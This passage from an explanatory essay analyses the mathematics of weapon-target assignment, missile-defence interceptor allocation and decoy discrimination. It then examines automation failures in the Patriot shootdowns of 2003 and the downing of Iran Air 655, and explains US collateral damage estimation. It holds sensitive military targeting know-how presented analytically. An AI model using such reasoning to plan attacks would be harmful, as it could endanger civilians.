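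Mammadov and colleagues report that their method produced better allocations in simulations, with less communication, than two earlier distributed methods. *Fully Tensorized GPU-accelerated Multi-population Evolutionary Algorithm for Constrained Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2025) uses a graphics processor to repeatedly alter and select whole populations of candidate solutions. It applies this method to a mathematical version of the problem with two aims, leaving few targets surviving and using few weapons, and notes that a solution is typically needed within seconds. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) uses a large language model to reassign weapons as the engagement develops.

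Simulations and test problems can show whether a method finds a low expected loss for the values and kill probabilities it is given, but they provide little evidence about whether those inputs would be right in a war. When the interceptors are identical, a language model cannot improve the allocation, because a sorted list already gives the best one.

### Protecting assets instead of stopping missiles

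Valuing each missile separately can mislead when several are aimed at the same place. Suppose two equally valuable radars each face two missiles, any one of which would destroy its target, and the defence has two interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of a kill. If it assigns one interceptor to each radar, both radars are lost, because a second missile still reaches each one. If it uses both interceptors to defend one radar, firing one at each missile, that radar survives 49% of the time. The two plans would score the same if all four missiles were given equal value.

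Hosein and Athans (1990) called the choice of which assets to defend and which to leave undefended "preferential defense", and gave a near-optimal method for identical weapons. The arithmetic is sound, and its use for missile silos may be uncontroversial. Applying it to towns would mean telling the residents of one town that they get no interceptors because dividing the interceptors between two towns would save neither.

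### Firing a salvo or looking between shots

A battery can fire several interceptors at a missile at once, or it can fire one, check the result and fire again only if necessary, a method called shoot-look-shoot. If each interceptor has a 70% chance of destroying the missile, firing two at once gives a 91% chance of a kill. Shoot-look-shoot with up to two interceptors gives the same 91% chance but uses only 1.3 interceptors on average, because the first one is enough 70% of the time.

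The advantage is larger with several threats, because the battery can use interceptors saved on one threat against another. In the example with missiles worth 10 and 4, it could fire one interceptor at each, then fire the other two at any that survived. The expected loss would fall from 1.26 to about 0.64, and two interceptors would be left over nearly half the time. *The Dynamic Weapon-Target Assignment Problem*, also by Hosein and Athans, extends the asset version to allocation in several stages. *Meeting Uncertain Threats with Feedback* (2026) compares allocation rules for this kind of defence and examines how the preferred rule changes with the defender's objective.

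But a battery can look before firing again only if it has time to wait for the first interception, judge whether it worked and attempt another. Moskowitz, Gassler and Paulhamus (2002), in *A Comparison of Tactical Ballistic Missile Defense Engagement Coordination Schemes*, noted that this was seldom possible for the ship-based systems they studied.

### Decoys

Shooting at everything wastes interceptors if the attacker has added decoys. *Discrimination Performance Requirements for Ballistic Missile Defense* (Weiner and Rocklin, 1994) studies how well a defence must tell decoys from warheads. The defence can mistake a warhead for a decoy and let it through, which Weiner and Rocklin call leakage, or mistake a decoy for a warhead and waste an interceptor. Moving the decision threshold reduces one error and increases the other, as in Ralston's rule for aircraft.

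They described the quality of a sensor by a number k, the distance between the average readings for warheads and decoys divided by the spread of the readings. Suppose an attack contains 10 warheads and 90 decoys, and the defence fires one interceptor at everything it classifies as a warhead. Their model then gives these approximate requirements:

| Share of warheads ignored | Interceptors needed, k = 2 | Interceptors needed, k = 3 |
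|---|---|---|
| 16% | 23 | 10 |
| 5% | 42 | 17 |
| 1% | 66 | 32 |

A cautious setting can leave more warheads unengaged when interceptors are scarce. Suppose the defence has 30 interceptors and a sensor with k = 2, and the objects arrive in random order. If the commander sets the threshold to ignore only 5% of warheads, the battery will run out of interceptors and engage about 6.8 of the 10. If the commander accepts ignoring 16%, it will engage 8.4. The right threshold therefore depends on how many interceptors are available as well as on how bad each type of error is.

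A second layer of defence can help more than a better threshold. Two layers that each let 10% of warheads through will together let through only 1%, unless the same decoy or disguise fools the sensors in both. Some systems use no threshold. *Parametric Classification Techniques for Theater Ballistic Missile Defense* (Silberman, 1998) describes a Navy approach for missiles known to carry one warhead each, in which the system fires at the most warhead-like object in the group.

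### Several batteries, one raid

Batteries that do not coordinate may all fire at the same missile and leave another alone. Moskowitz and colleagues simulated four ships defending against 20 missiles arriving within ten seconds of one another. Each ship could usually handle five engagements at once, so the force had just enough capacity. Engaging one missile twice therefore usually left another without an interceptor. The researchers ran four schemes for allocating interceptors 100 times each, first with perfect information.

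When the ships fired freely, four or five missiles usually went unengaged. Giving each ship its own places to defend was worse, often leaving six unengaged, because one ship faced nine missiles while another faced none. Having ships announce each launch, so that others could hold fire, worked better than either. The best scheme, which was nearly perfect, had the ships share their possible shots before launching and run the same selection program, so that they all agreed on who should fire.

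The researchers then added realistic radar and communication errors. The ships' network now carried an average of 1.3 track numbers for each tracked object, so two ships could fire at one missile, believing it was two. This duplication caused 88% of the double engagements under the best scheme, and the scheme lost much of its advantage over announcing launches. At least one missile got through in 399 of the 400 runs. For this force, making the radar picture more accurate would probably have helped more than further improving the selection program.

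Coordination also adds a new way for the defence to fail. Shafer and colleagues wanted units to revert smoothly to acting alone when they lost contact. In the algorithm that Mammadov and colleagues published, each unit waits for bids from all the others before it updates the allocation, so a destroyed battery or a jammed link could hold up the round of bidding unless the designers added a time limit.

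### Iron Dome

Israel has used Iron Dome against short-range rockets since 2011. Its radar tracks a rocket, and a computer predicts where it will land. The battery engages rockets heading for populated or otherwise defended areas and lets the others fall. In the assignment formula, this amounts to giving open ground a value of zero, so intercepting a rocket headed there gains nothing. This saves many interceptors because many of the rockets are inaccurate. In November 2012, the Israeli military counted 1,506 rockets fired from Gaza in eight days, of which Iron Dome intercepted 421, while 58 fell in built-up areas.

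The military put the success rate at about 85% in that campaign and about 90% in the 2014 war. These rates cover only the rockets the system tried to stop. They also differ from the p in the formula, which is the chance that a single interceptor stops a rocket. If a battery fired two interceptors at every rocket and stopped 90% of the rockets, each interceptor would have had only about a 68% chance of success.

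Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, disputed the official interception rates. He studied videos of interceptor smoke trails and concluded that Iron Dome had destroyed perhaps 5 to 10% of the warheads in 2012, because most interceptors seemed to approach from the side or from behind. Defenders of the system replied that amateur videos could not show the geometry of an interception, and that such a low rate was inconsistent with the small number of Israeli casualties. In *The Effectiveness of Rocket Attacks and Defenses in Israel* (2018), Michael Armstrong of Brock University used data on rockets, casualties and damage to estimate that the system had stopped less than 32% of threatening rockets in 2012 and 59 to 75% in 2014.

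Some of this disagreement is about what to count. Armstrong included threatening rockets that fell outside the areas Iron Dome was defending. Postol counted only destroyed warheads, although an interceptor can also knock a rocket off course. These differences do not obviously explain a gap between 10% and 85%, and Israel has not published the engagement records that could settle the question. Armstrong's approach seems more convincing than the videos because it starts from the damage the system is supposed to prevent, though it has to separate the effect of interceptors from that of sirens and shelters.

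Supply has become a more pressing concern, especially for the systems that stop larger missiles. During the twelve-day war with Iran in June 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Israel was running low on Arrow interceptors, which it uses against long-range ballistic missiles. The United States fired more than 100 THAAD interceptors in Israel's defence, by press estimates about a quarter of its stock, and replacing them will take years. A shortage raises the value of keeping each interceptor, so a battery following the formula would let through missiles that it would have engaged before the shortage.

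Even so, calculation suits missile defence better than most other decisions to fire. A radar can measure a rocket's path, which allows a good prediction of where it will land. The crew may have only seconds, far too little time to compare allocations by hand. Rockets also have nobody on board, so engaging a harmless one mainly wastes an interceptor and creates a risk from falling debris. This is true only if the object really is a rocket. In 2003 an American Patriot battery classified a British jet as a missile and shot it down.

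The values assigned to defended sites are harder to justify than the predicted trajectories, because radar cannot measure how many interceptors a power station deserves compared with a town. The example with two missiles shows how much can depend on these values. Better allocation is also of little use against a large enough raid. If 20 equally dangerous missiles arrive and the defence has 10 interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of stopping a missile, on average it will stop at most seven and at least 13 will get through.

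An enemy who learns the rule can exploit it, for instance by firing cheap rockets at a defended town to empty the defender's launchers before sending better ones. Weiner and Rocklin therefore looked for defences that would achieve their goal whatever tactics the attacker chose. Such defences guard against surprises, but planning for the worst attack can require many more interceptors than planning for the most likely one.

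### The same arithmetic against targets on the ground

Keevers (2017), in *Naval Gunfire Support Under Uncertainty*, asked when a ship shelling a target ashore should give up. In his simplified model, each shot costs 1 and destroying the target is worth r. If the chance of a hit is known, the ship should fire as long as r times that chance is greater than 1. With r at 5 and a hit chance of 25%, each shot is worth 1.25 on average, so the ship should keep firing until it hits, however many times it misses.

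The answer changes if the 25% is only an estimate. Suppose the crew are about as confident in it as they would be after seeing two hits in eight shots. One miss lowers the estimate to two in nine, and a second lowers it to two in ten. The expected gain from another shot is then 5 × 0.2, or 1, which no longer exceeds the cost, so the ship withdraws. If the estimate were as firm as one based on 20 hits in 80 shots, it would take 20 misses to reach the same point. Keevers found that a crew who never revised their estimate could do worse than one who never fired.

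He found it worth firing for longer when there were several similar targets, because the crew also learns from each shot about their chances against the rest. When ammunition is limited, the decision to fire again must also take into account what that shot could achieve elsewhere. *Optimal Threshold Policy for Sequential Weapon Target Assignment* deals with a bomber that has limited ammunition, visits targets in turn and must decide after each miss whether to fire again or move on.

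Keevers's cost of 1 represents what the ship gives up by staying in the area. His model has no term for where missed shells land. An interceptor that misses also comes down somewhere, but a shell that misses hits the ground near its target. If people live there, the cost of a shot should include the harm a miss would do to them. Including that harm could make even the first shot a bad choice.

The problem is more serious when the target may be misidentified. *Modeling Cognitive and Tactical Aspects in Hunter-Killer Missions* (Berman, 2006) models an armed drone that visits a list of suspicious sites. At each site, an operator has a limited time to classify what is there as valuable, such as a rocket launcher, or worthless, such as a dummy, a bush or a civilian vehicle. If time runs out before the operator decides, the drone attacks under a "greedy" policy and moves on under a "cautious" one.

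Suppose the drone visits 100 sites, of which 20 hold valuable targets. The operator reaches a decision in time at 80% of the sites and is right in 90% of those decisions. With these invented figures, the two policies would lead to the following attacks:

| Policy when time runs out | Valuable targets attacked | Worthless objects attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 14.4 | 6.4 |
| Greedy | 18.4 | 22.4 |

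The greedy policy attacks four more valuable targets, but also 16 more worthless objects. At an unclassified site, the operator knows only the base rate of 20%. Under the basic threshold formula, attacking then makes sense only if missing a valuable target is more than four times as bad as attacking a worthless one.

Berman acknowledged that a greedy policy causes more collateral damage, but thought it might suit missions in which time was scarcer than ammunition and attacking the wrong object carried little penalty. He also allowed for stress, which can make some operators decide too hastily and others hesitate until time runs out. A planner who shortens the time at each site to visit more of them may therefore leave more decisions to the default policy.

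The thesis scores a mission on the share of valuable targets killed, the share of munitions used, the number of sites visited and the time taken. An attack on a civilian vehicle lowers the score only because it uses up munitions and time. In missile defence, a false alarm would do little harm beyond wasting munitions and time, but an attack on a civilian vehicle may also kill people inside it.

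## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and Iran Air Flight 655

The Patriot is an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft, cruise missiles and shorter-range ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks objects, and its computer classifies them by how they move and whether they answer an electronic query. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each launch, while in automatic mode the battery fires unless an operator stops it.

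The United States and four allies deployed about 60 Patriot batteries for the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, mainly to stop ballistic missiles. The batteries had no general air-defence role, but they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005) judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended and stopped at least eight, and none of the nine did any damage. In the same weeks, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

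### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British board of inquiry, a symbol on the crew's screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming at them. They queried it electronically and got no friendly reply. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly.

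The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide. The Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and reflected the threat from Iraq. The aircraft did not identify itself because its transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Procedures existed for flying home without a transponder, but the airmen did not know they needed them.

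The battery was also short of information. Its encrypted query system worked, but the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted system that all coalition aircraft used. A power failure may have stopped the Tornado from responding to either system, so it is unclear how much the codes would have helped. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

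US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but listed those rules among the causes of the accident. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

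The British summary omits the battery's operating mode. The Defense Science Board task force described Patriot operations in the war as largely automatic, but according to the British account, this crew made a decision.

### The F-16 and the Hornet

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an Iraqi one and fired an anti-radiation missile that destroyed the radar dish but hurt nobody, according to We Are The Mighty, a military news site. Patriot radars locked on to friendly aircraft so often that pilots feared flying near them, as Ding (2024) notes in *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents.

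UPI (2003) reported that Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot, named the Patriots as one of his main worries in his last email home. On 2 April a Patriot shot down his F/A-18 Hornet near Karbala and killed him. There are two accounts of how it happened.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version. A battery mistook the Hornet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The reports reinforced one another, and the command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

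The other account is from John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led a study of its crews after the shootdowns. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), commanders had reacted to the loss of the Tornado by putting launchers on standby. The batteries stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready, which gave commanders a chance to check before firing. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The officer in charge at the command centre ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the interceptor searched for the nonexistent missile and found White's aircraft instead.

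If Central Command is right, the officers decided to fire because they trusted incorrect information, whereas on Hawley's account nobody decided to fire. The standby order had in effect changed the crews' role from vetoing launches to initiating them, but the same command both prepared for a launch and initiated it.

Both versions are consistent with a known fault. According to Ding, when Patriot radars worked close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce false missile tracks. If that happened here, the two batteries' reports had a common cause and should have counted as one piece of evidence.

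### One missile for every 4,500 friendly flights

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war, while the enemy fired nine ballistic missiles. There were more than 4,500 friendly flights for each missile, which the task force rounded to 4,000 to one. A "hostile" classification was more likely to be right than wrong only if the evidence for it was more than 4,500 times as probable given a missile as given a friendly aircraft. For the crew to be 90% sure, this likelihood ratio had to be 41,000.

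Suppose the software recognised every real missile. The reliability of its alarms would then depend on how often it misclassified a friendly flight:

| Friendly flights misclassified | False alarms in 41,000 flights | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 0.4 | 96% |

The actual error rate, counting only errors that ended in a shootdown, was about 1 in 20,000. The other nine of the 11 engagements, or 82%, were against real missiles. (Ding counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, but that includes the F-16, which the Patriot never fired at.) There were also far more than 41,000 opportunities for error, because many radars could see the same flight many times. The task force put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions.

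Whether 82% was good enough depends on how many people a missed missile would kill. In 1991 a Patriot with a timing error in its software failed to stop a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. If a missed missile kills 28 people and a wrongful engagement kills two, the threshold for firing is 2 / (2 + 28), or about 7%. Most missiles would kill fewer people, which would raise the threshold, but 82% is far above 7%. A commander looking only at the total might reasonably have accepted the two shootdowns in exchange for the nine interceptions.

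But the total combines two very different rules. All nine successes were against ballistic missiles, while the Tornado crew died under the rule for anti-radiation missiles. Suppose planners had expected Iraq to fire one anti-radiation missile in the whole war. If 5% of friendly aircraft failed to answer a query (an invented figure), silence would multiply the odds that a track was a missile by at most 20. Its flight profile would still have to be about 2,000 times more typical of an anti-radiation missile than of a friendly aircraft to make the odds even. A profile that also fits a jet descending to its base by the published procedure can't be nearly that distinctive.

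The likely loss from an anti-radiation missile was also much smaller than the loss at Dhahran. The Army lost one radar and no lives to the F-16's missile, though another hit might have killed soldiers or left troops exposed to ballistic missiles. The base rate and the likely loss were therefore both reasons for a stricter rule, which would not have prevented any of the nine interceptions.

The task force thought the friend-or-foe query system had "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown the same weakness, and the members were puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The weakness matters a great deal when many friendly aircraft are flying, because each failed reply leaves less evidence to identify a friendly aircraft.

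### Crews trained to trust the system

Hawley traced the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. A contractor's engineer told him that Patriot's automatic firing logic had come from that system. Heavy automation suited Safeguard because people would accept almost any risk of error in a nuclear war. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where objects are far more numerous and harder to tell apart. Early studies that Hawley worked on supported the view that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance was not to use that mode.

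The 1991 Gulf War changed this. Ballistic missiles arrived too fast for operators to manage each engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode. The Army was pleased with the result, despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about automatic mode but, by his account, it had no effect. The Army then staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers and gave them less training. A senior specialist on the Army's later investigation told him that his paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

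The British board found that by then the Army was training Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats and included little about false alarms. Hawley complained that instructors measured success by how well crews performed fixed drills. An Army general described the crews' working day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argued that under those conditions a poorly trained crew makes the system fully automatic in practice, even if an operator can stop it.

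Ding assigns less of the blame to the crews. He doubts that more experienced operators could have prevented much, because the query system gave them little time or information to overrule the computer. He blames the way the Army bought the software. The contractor wrote it to fixed requirements, and soldiers tried it only near the end, when it was too late to change the basic design. Testing had revealed that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but nobody corrected the fault or covered it in training.

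Both explanations partly fit the Tornado case. The crew had a minute and almost no view of the surrounding airspace, so better judgement could not have helped much. But if someone had taught them that a returning jet with a dead transponder could look exactly like what they saw, they might have held fire for the few seconds that would have made a difference.

The Defense Science Board task force recommended fixing the query system, linking batteries to other radars and giving operators more control over each engagement. It also suggested safe return corridors for aircraft. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command called for a query check on every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure. The US Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley wrote in 2017 that training was still too short,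 and that crews in tests of new software still made similar mistakes when events did not follow the script.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats inside Iranian waters in the Strait of Hormuz. An airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airfield, and flew towards the ship. The ship's Aegis system correctly tracked the airliner as it climbed, but crew members reported that it was descending. The captain, Will Rogers, fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on board.

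The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains the Navy's inquiry under Rear Admiral William Fogarty and a review of it by Admiral William Crowe, Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The ship's crew labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile" soon after take-off. An operator then picked up a military transponder code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the airliner was not sending that code. He had left his equipment pointed at the airfield, so he may have picked up another aircraft there.

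Rogers had less than five minutes to decide whether to fire. The aircraft did not answer radio warnings, and it had left 27 minutes behind any scheduled airline departure. It was three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor, and he believed airliners usually kept closer to it. When the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, an officer began reporting that its altitude was falling. Three other crew members agreed, though perhaps not independently. Rogers gave the order to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first of these reports, when the airliner was above 13,000 feet.

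The Navy and Congress attributed the mistake partly to "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread evidence against it. Later researchers put more weight on overload and a poor display. Aegis showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to compare successive readings in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam, told Ding that he had pressed for an indicator of altitude change in the mid-1970s and ended up screaming at his boss about it. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended considering such an indicator.

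The computer may also have confused the ship's crew by changing the airliner's track number. According to one reconstruction that Ding cites, it gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. If this is right, crew members who looked up the old number saw an accurate reading of the Navy aircraft's falling altitude and took it for the airliner's.

Crowe did not think the altitude error had decided the outcome, because so much else was uncertain and so little time was left. Nor did he think the F-14 label had been critical, because without it the contact would have remained "assumed hostile" and the crew would probably have acted in the same way. His reasoning defends the captain, but it also implies that a crew that made neither mistake would probably have shot down the airliner too, which is a serious criticism of the rule the captain was following.

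Crowe also discounted several clues in the airliner's favour because an attacker could have imitated them. An attacker might fly in a civilian corridor, since corridors covered more than half the Gulf. But if airliners are almost always in a corridor and an attacker is there half the time, being in one still halves the odds that an aircraft is hostile. An attacker could also use a civilian transponder code, though the Iranian jets that had threatened American ships that April had sent no code. None of these clues was enough to clear the airliner, but together they should have lowered the estimated odds that it was hostile. The crew of the frigate USS Sides, working with the Vincennes, judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*.

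In the Patriot cases, crews accepted a wrong classification from the system. On the Vincennes, the tracking data were correct, but crew members misread or misreported them before they reached the captain. Telling that crew to trust machines less would have been poor advice. Aegis also could not identify an aircraft's type, so the crew had to do it.

### Stark and the cost of holding fire

In May 1987, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the American frigate USS Stark in the Gulf and killed 37 sailors. The Stark never fired back. In response, the Navy revised the rules of engagement that Rogers would later follow, stressing that captains did not have to wait for an attack and had an "unambiguous responsibility" to protect their ships. It also warned airlines that aircraft that failed to identify themselves could be at risk.

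After the attack on the Stark, it was reasonable to remind captains that holding fire could kill their crews. But the revised rules applied in busy civilian airspace, where a wrongful engagement could kill far more people. If a missed threat kills 37 people, as on the Stark, and a wrongful engagement kills 290, firing lowers expected deaths only when the probability that the aircraft is hostile exceeds 290 / (290 + 37), or about 89%. That threshold falls to 50% if the captain expects to lose 290 of his own sailors. A rule that treats an unidentified aircraft as hostile until someone proves otherwise lets the captain fire without reaching either threshold.

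A ban on risky shots can also increase deaths, because the enemy will kill more of a force that holds its fire. The Defense Science Board (1996) put friendly fire at 10 to 20% of casualties historically, and warned that the rules which minimise friendly fire usually do not minimise total casualties. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire caused 35 of 148 American combat deaths, or 24%, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Avoiding Fratricide* (1993). Military writers had often put the share at 2%, which the Office considered much too low. It thought the 1991 share was high partly because the enemy had killed so few Americans and partly because investigators could now trace more of the deaths. The share is therefore a poor guide to whether the rules are too loose.

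According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025), a similar mistake happened in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and a missile passed within about 100 feet of another. Both airmen in the downed jet survived. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* reports that the ship had been defending itself against drones and cruise missiles for hours, and its crew mistook the jets for more of them.

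### The case for automatic fire

Hawley does not want to abolish the automatic mode. If many ballistic missiles arrive at once, operators who must approve every shot will fall behind, as will those who distrust the computer and keep interfering. The three deaths in 2003 have to be weighed against the lives that the nine interceptions may have saved.

The Air Force's restrictions after White's death show the risk of the opposite policy. The Air Force, which controlled the Patriots' engagements, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. A ballistic missile often arrives before anyone can obtain that approval, so Hawley considered the batteries out of action. No more ballistic missiles came, so the policy caused no losses in that war. Similar restrictions were still in force when he wrote in 2017.

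Hawley objected mainly that the automatic mode was all or nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement. Armies could instead set the degree of automation by type of target, with automatic fire at ballistic missiles and a human decision for suspected anti-radiation missiles. That might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved White, because the false track that led to his death was of a ballistic missile. Preventing that error would have required checking whether the second battery's report was independent of the first battery's.

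## Civilian casualty estimates and limits in US targeting

Staff planning an air strike on a building usually have more time than the Patriot and Vincennes crews, who had minutes at most to decide what was flying towards them. Much of the staff's calculation concerns civilians near the target. The US armed forces call the procedure for predicting harm to these civilians collateral damage estimation. For years they paired it with a casualty cut-off value, which they used to decide when an estimate was high enough to refer the strike to a more senior authority.

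The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out the procedure for estimating civilian harm. The government released this instruction under the Freedom of Information Act, and a classified edition has since replaced it. Commanders must apply the method when they judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. The Joint Chiefs intended the estimates to be cautious, but warned that they are not "an exact science".

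### From the no-strike list to the casualty estimate

The commander responsible for a region approves a no-strike list of places that forces there should not attack. It includes hospitals, schools, embassies, religious and cultural sites, cemeteries, power lines and large canals. Sites that serve both civilians and the enemy's forces are called "dual-use" and need extra analysis before an attack.

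An analyst examines each proposed target at up to five levels. The process stops if nobody has positively identified the target. Otherwise, the analyst marks a hazard area around it and looks for civilians and civilian objects inside. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can end. If there are any, the estimate is "high" and the analyst moves to the next level, where a more specific choice of weapon usually shrinks the hazard area.

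| Level | What the analyst does | What a "low" result permits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches one large area that allows for nearly every conventional weapon | An attack without tactical restrictions |
| 2 | Uses a smaller area suited to guided weapons as a group | An attack with guided weapons |
| 3 | Uses the area for a particular weapon and way of delivering it | An attack with that weapon, delivered that way |
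| 4 | Considers the construction of nearby buildings, usually assuming that the warhead explodes underground or inside the target | An attack under those conditions |
| 5 | Estimates the number of civilian casualties | An attack, perhaps only at certain hours, if the estimate does not exceed the cut-off |

Restrictions that protect civilians can increase other risks. A bomb that spares the houses next door may also fail to destroy the target, and a direction of approach that is safer for civilians may be more dangerous for the aircrew. The Joint Chiefs describe the method as a way to balance risks to the mission, to friendly forces and to civilians. The method doesn't specify how much of one risk to accept in order to reduce another, so the commander has to decide.

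At the first three levels, a "low" result means that a person standing in the open outside the hazard area has less than a 10% chance of a serious wound. If 20 people stood just beyond the edge, the strike could seriously wound almost two of them on average, yet the analyst would not have calculated any casualties. The real risk is probably lower, because the tables round the distances up. Level 4 uses a different standard, less than 1% structural damage to nearby buildings from blast, and assumes that civilians are indoors.

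The analyst calculates casualties only at Level 5. A target reaches that level if the analyst cannot keep civilian objects out of the hazard area at the earlier levels. Some targets go to Level 5 regardless, including dual-use sites and places where the enemy is holding people as human shields.

### How the estimate works

The calculation multiplies three quantities:

expected casualties = affected area × population density × fraction harmed.

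Suppose a strike would affect 2,000 square metres of housing, with 0.01 people per square metre, and would harm 30% of the people there. The area would contain 20 people, and the estimate would be 6 casualties. If the true density were three times as high, there would be 60 people and the estimate should have been 18. Because the estimate is the product of the three inputs, an error in any one of them changes it by the same factor.

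The instruction allows only two values for the fraction harmed, 1 and 0.25, so the analyst cannot choose 0.3. The value is 1 for everyone outdoors in the hazard area and for people in buildings close to the explosion, and 0.25 for people in buildings farther out. In the example, the estimate would be either 20 or 5. Counting everyone outdoors in the hazard area as a casualty probably overstates the harm, which fits the aim of caution.

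The density usually comes from tables prepared for each country or region. They list how many people to expect per 1,000 square feet in a house, school, shop or office by day, by night and during special events such as religious holidays. Analysts should use better information when they have it, for example from several days of aerial surveillance. The tables are based on standard maximum densities, so in ordinary times they again tend to overestimate the number of people present.

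People move during a war, though. Families abandon one street and crowd into the cellars of another. Marc Garlasco, who worked on American targeting for the 2003 invasion of Iraq and later investigated air strikes for the United Nations, told the trade newspaper Defense Daily that his colleagues had relied on historical census figures, which he thought were so old that they built a bias into the models. An earlier edition of the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) required images less than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested a change. The population of a besieged district can change several times in 90 days, although images that old may be adequate for a factory in a quiet province.

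The analyst calculates separate totals for day, night and special events, adds any human shields, and rounds up to the next whole number. Having separate totals can save lives with little drawback. If a strike near a school would cause an estimated 40 casualties by day and none at night, the analyst can restrict it to the night.

If every total exceeds the limit, the result is "high", and the strike needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President unless they have delegated the decision. The label therefore depends on policy as well as on the danger to civilians. An estimate of 8 is "high" under a limit of 5 but "low" under a limit of 10.

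The estimate is also too imprecise for an exact cut-off. If the population density could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, an estimate of 10 could mean anything from about 3 to 30, which is a range that includes a limit of 15. Comparing the estimate with the limit is informative when the estimate is 1 or 100, but close to the limit the result depends mostly on the analyst's assumptions.

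### What the calculation leaves out

According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the method assumes that weapons work as designed, so it does not account for bombs whose guidance fails. It also omits passers-by whose presence nobody can predict, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars, and secondary explosions, such as those of stored ammunition hit by a bomb. The instruction does not require an estimate for tank guns, machine guns and most other direct-fire weapons, and the method does not limit a unit's right of self-defence.

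A strike in Mosul shows how much these omissions can matter. On 17 March 2017, an American aircraft dropped one bomb on a building in the city's west to kill two Islamic State snipers. According to Defense Daily's account of the Pentagon's investigation, the bomb set off explosives that the group had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance of the building for two days. The general who approved the strike did not know that so many civilians were inside, and the investigating officer concluded that the general would have refused if he had known. A correct count of the people inside would have solved only part of the problem, because the method would still have left out the planted explosives.

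The calculation also omits mistaken identity, although this is not on the list of exclusions. The analyst confirms that somebody has identified the target, then treats the identification as certain. According to a footnote in the instruction itself, "most collateral damage incidents result from target misidentification".

Suppose a drone crew is about to strike a car carrying four people on an empty road. No bystanders are near, so the civilian casualty estimate is 0. If there is a 10% chance that the four are civilians, the expected number of civilian deaths is 0.1 × 4, or 0.4. A hundred such strikes, each with an estimate of 0, would kill about 40 civilians. In August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because the military had mistaken an aid worker's car for one carrying a bomb.

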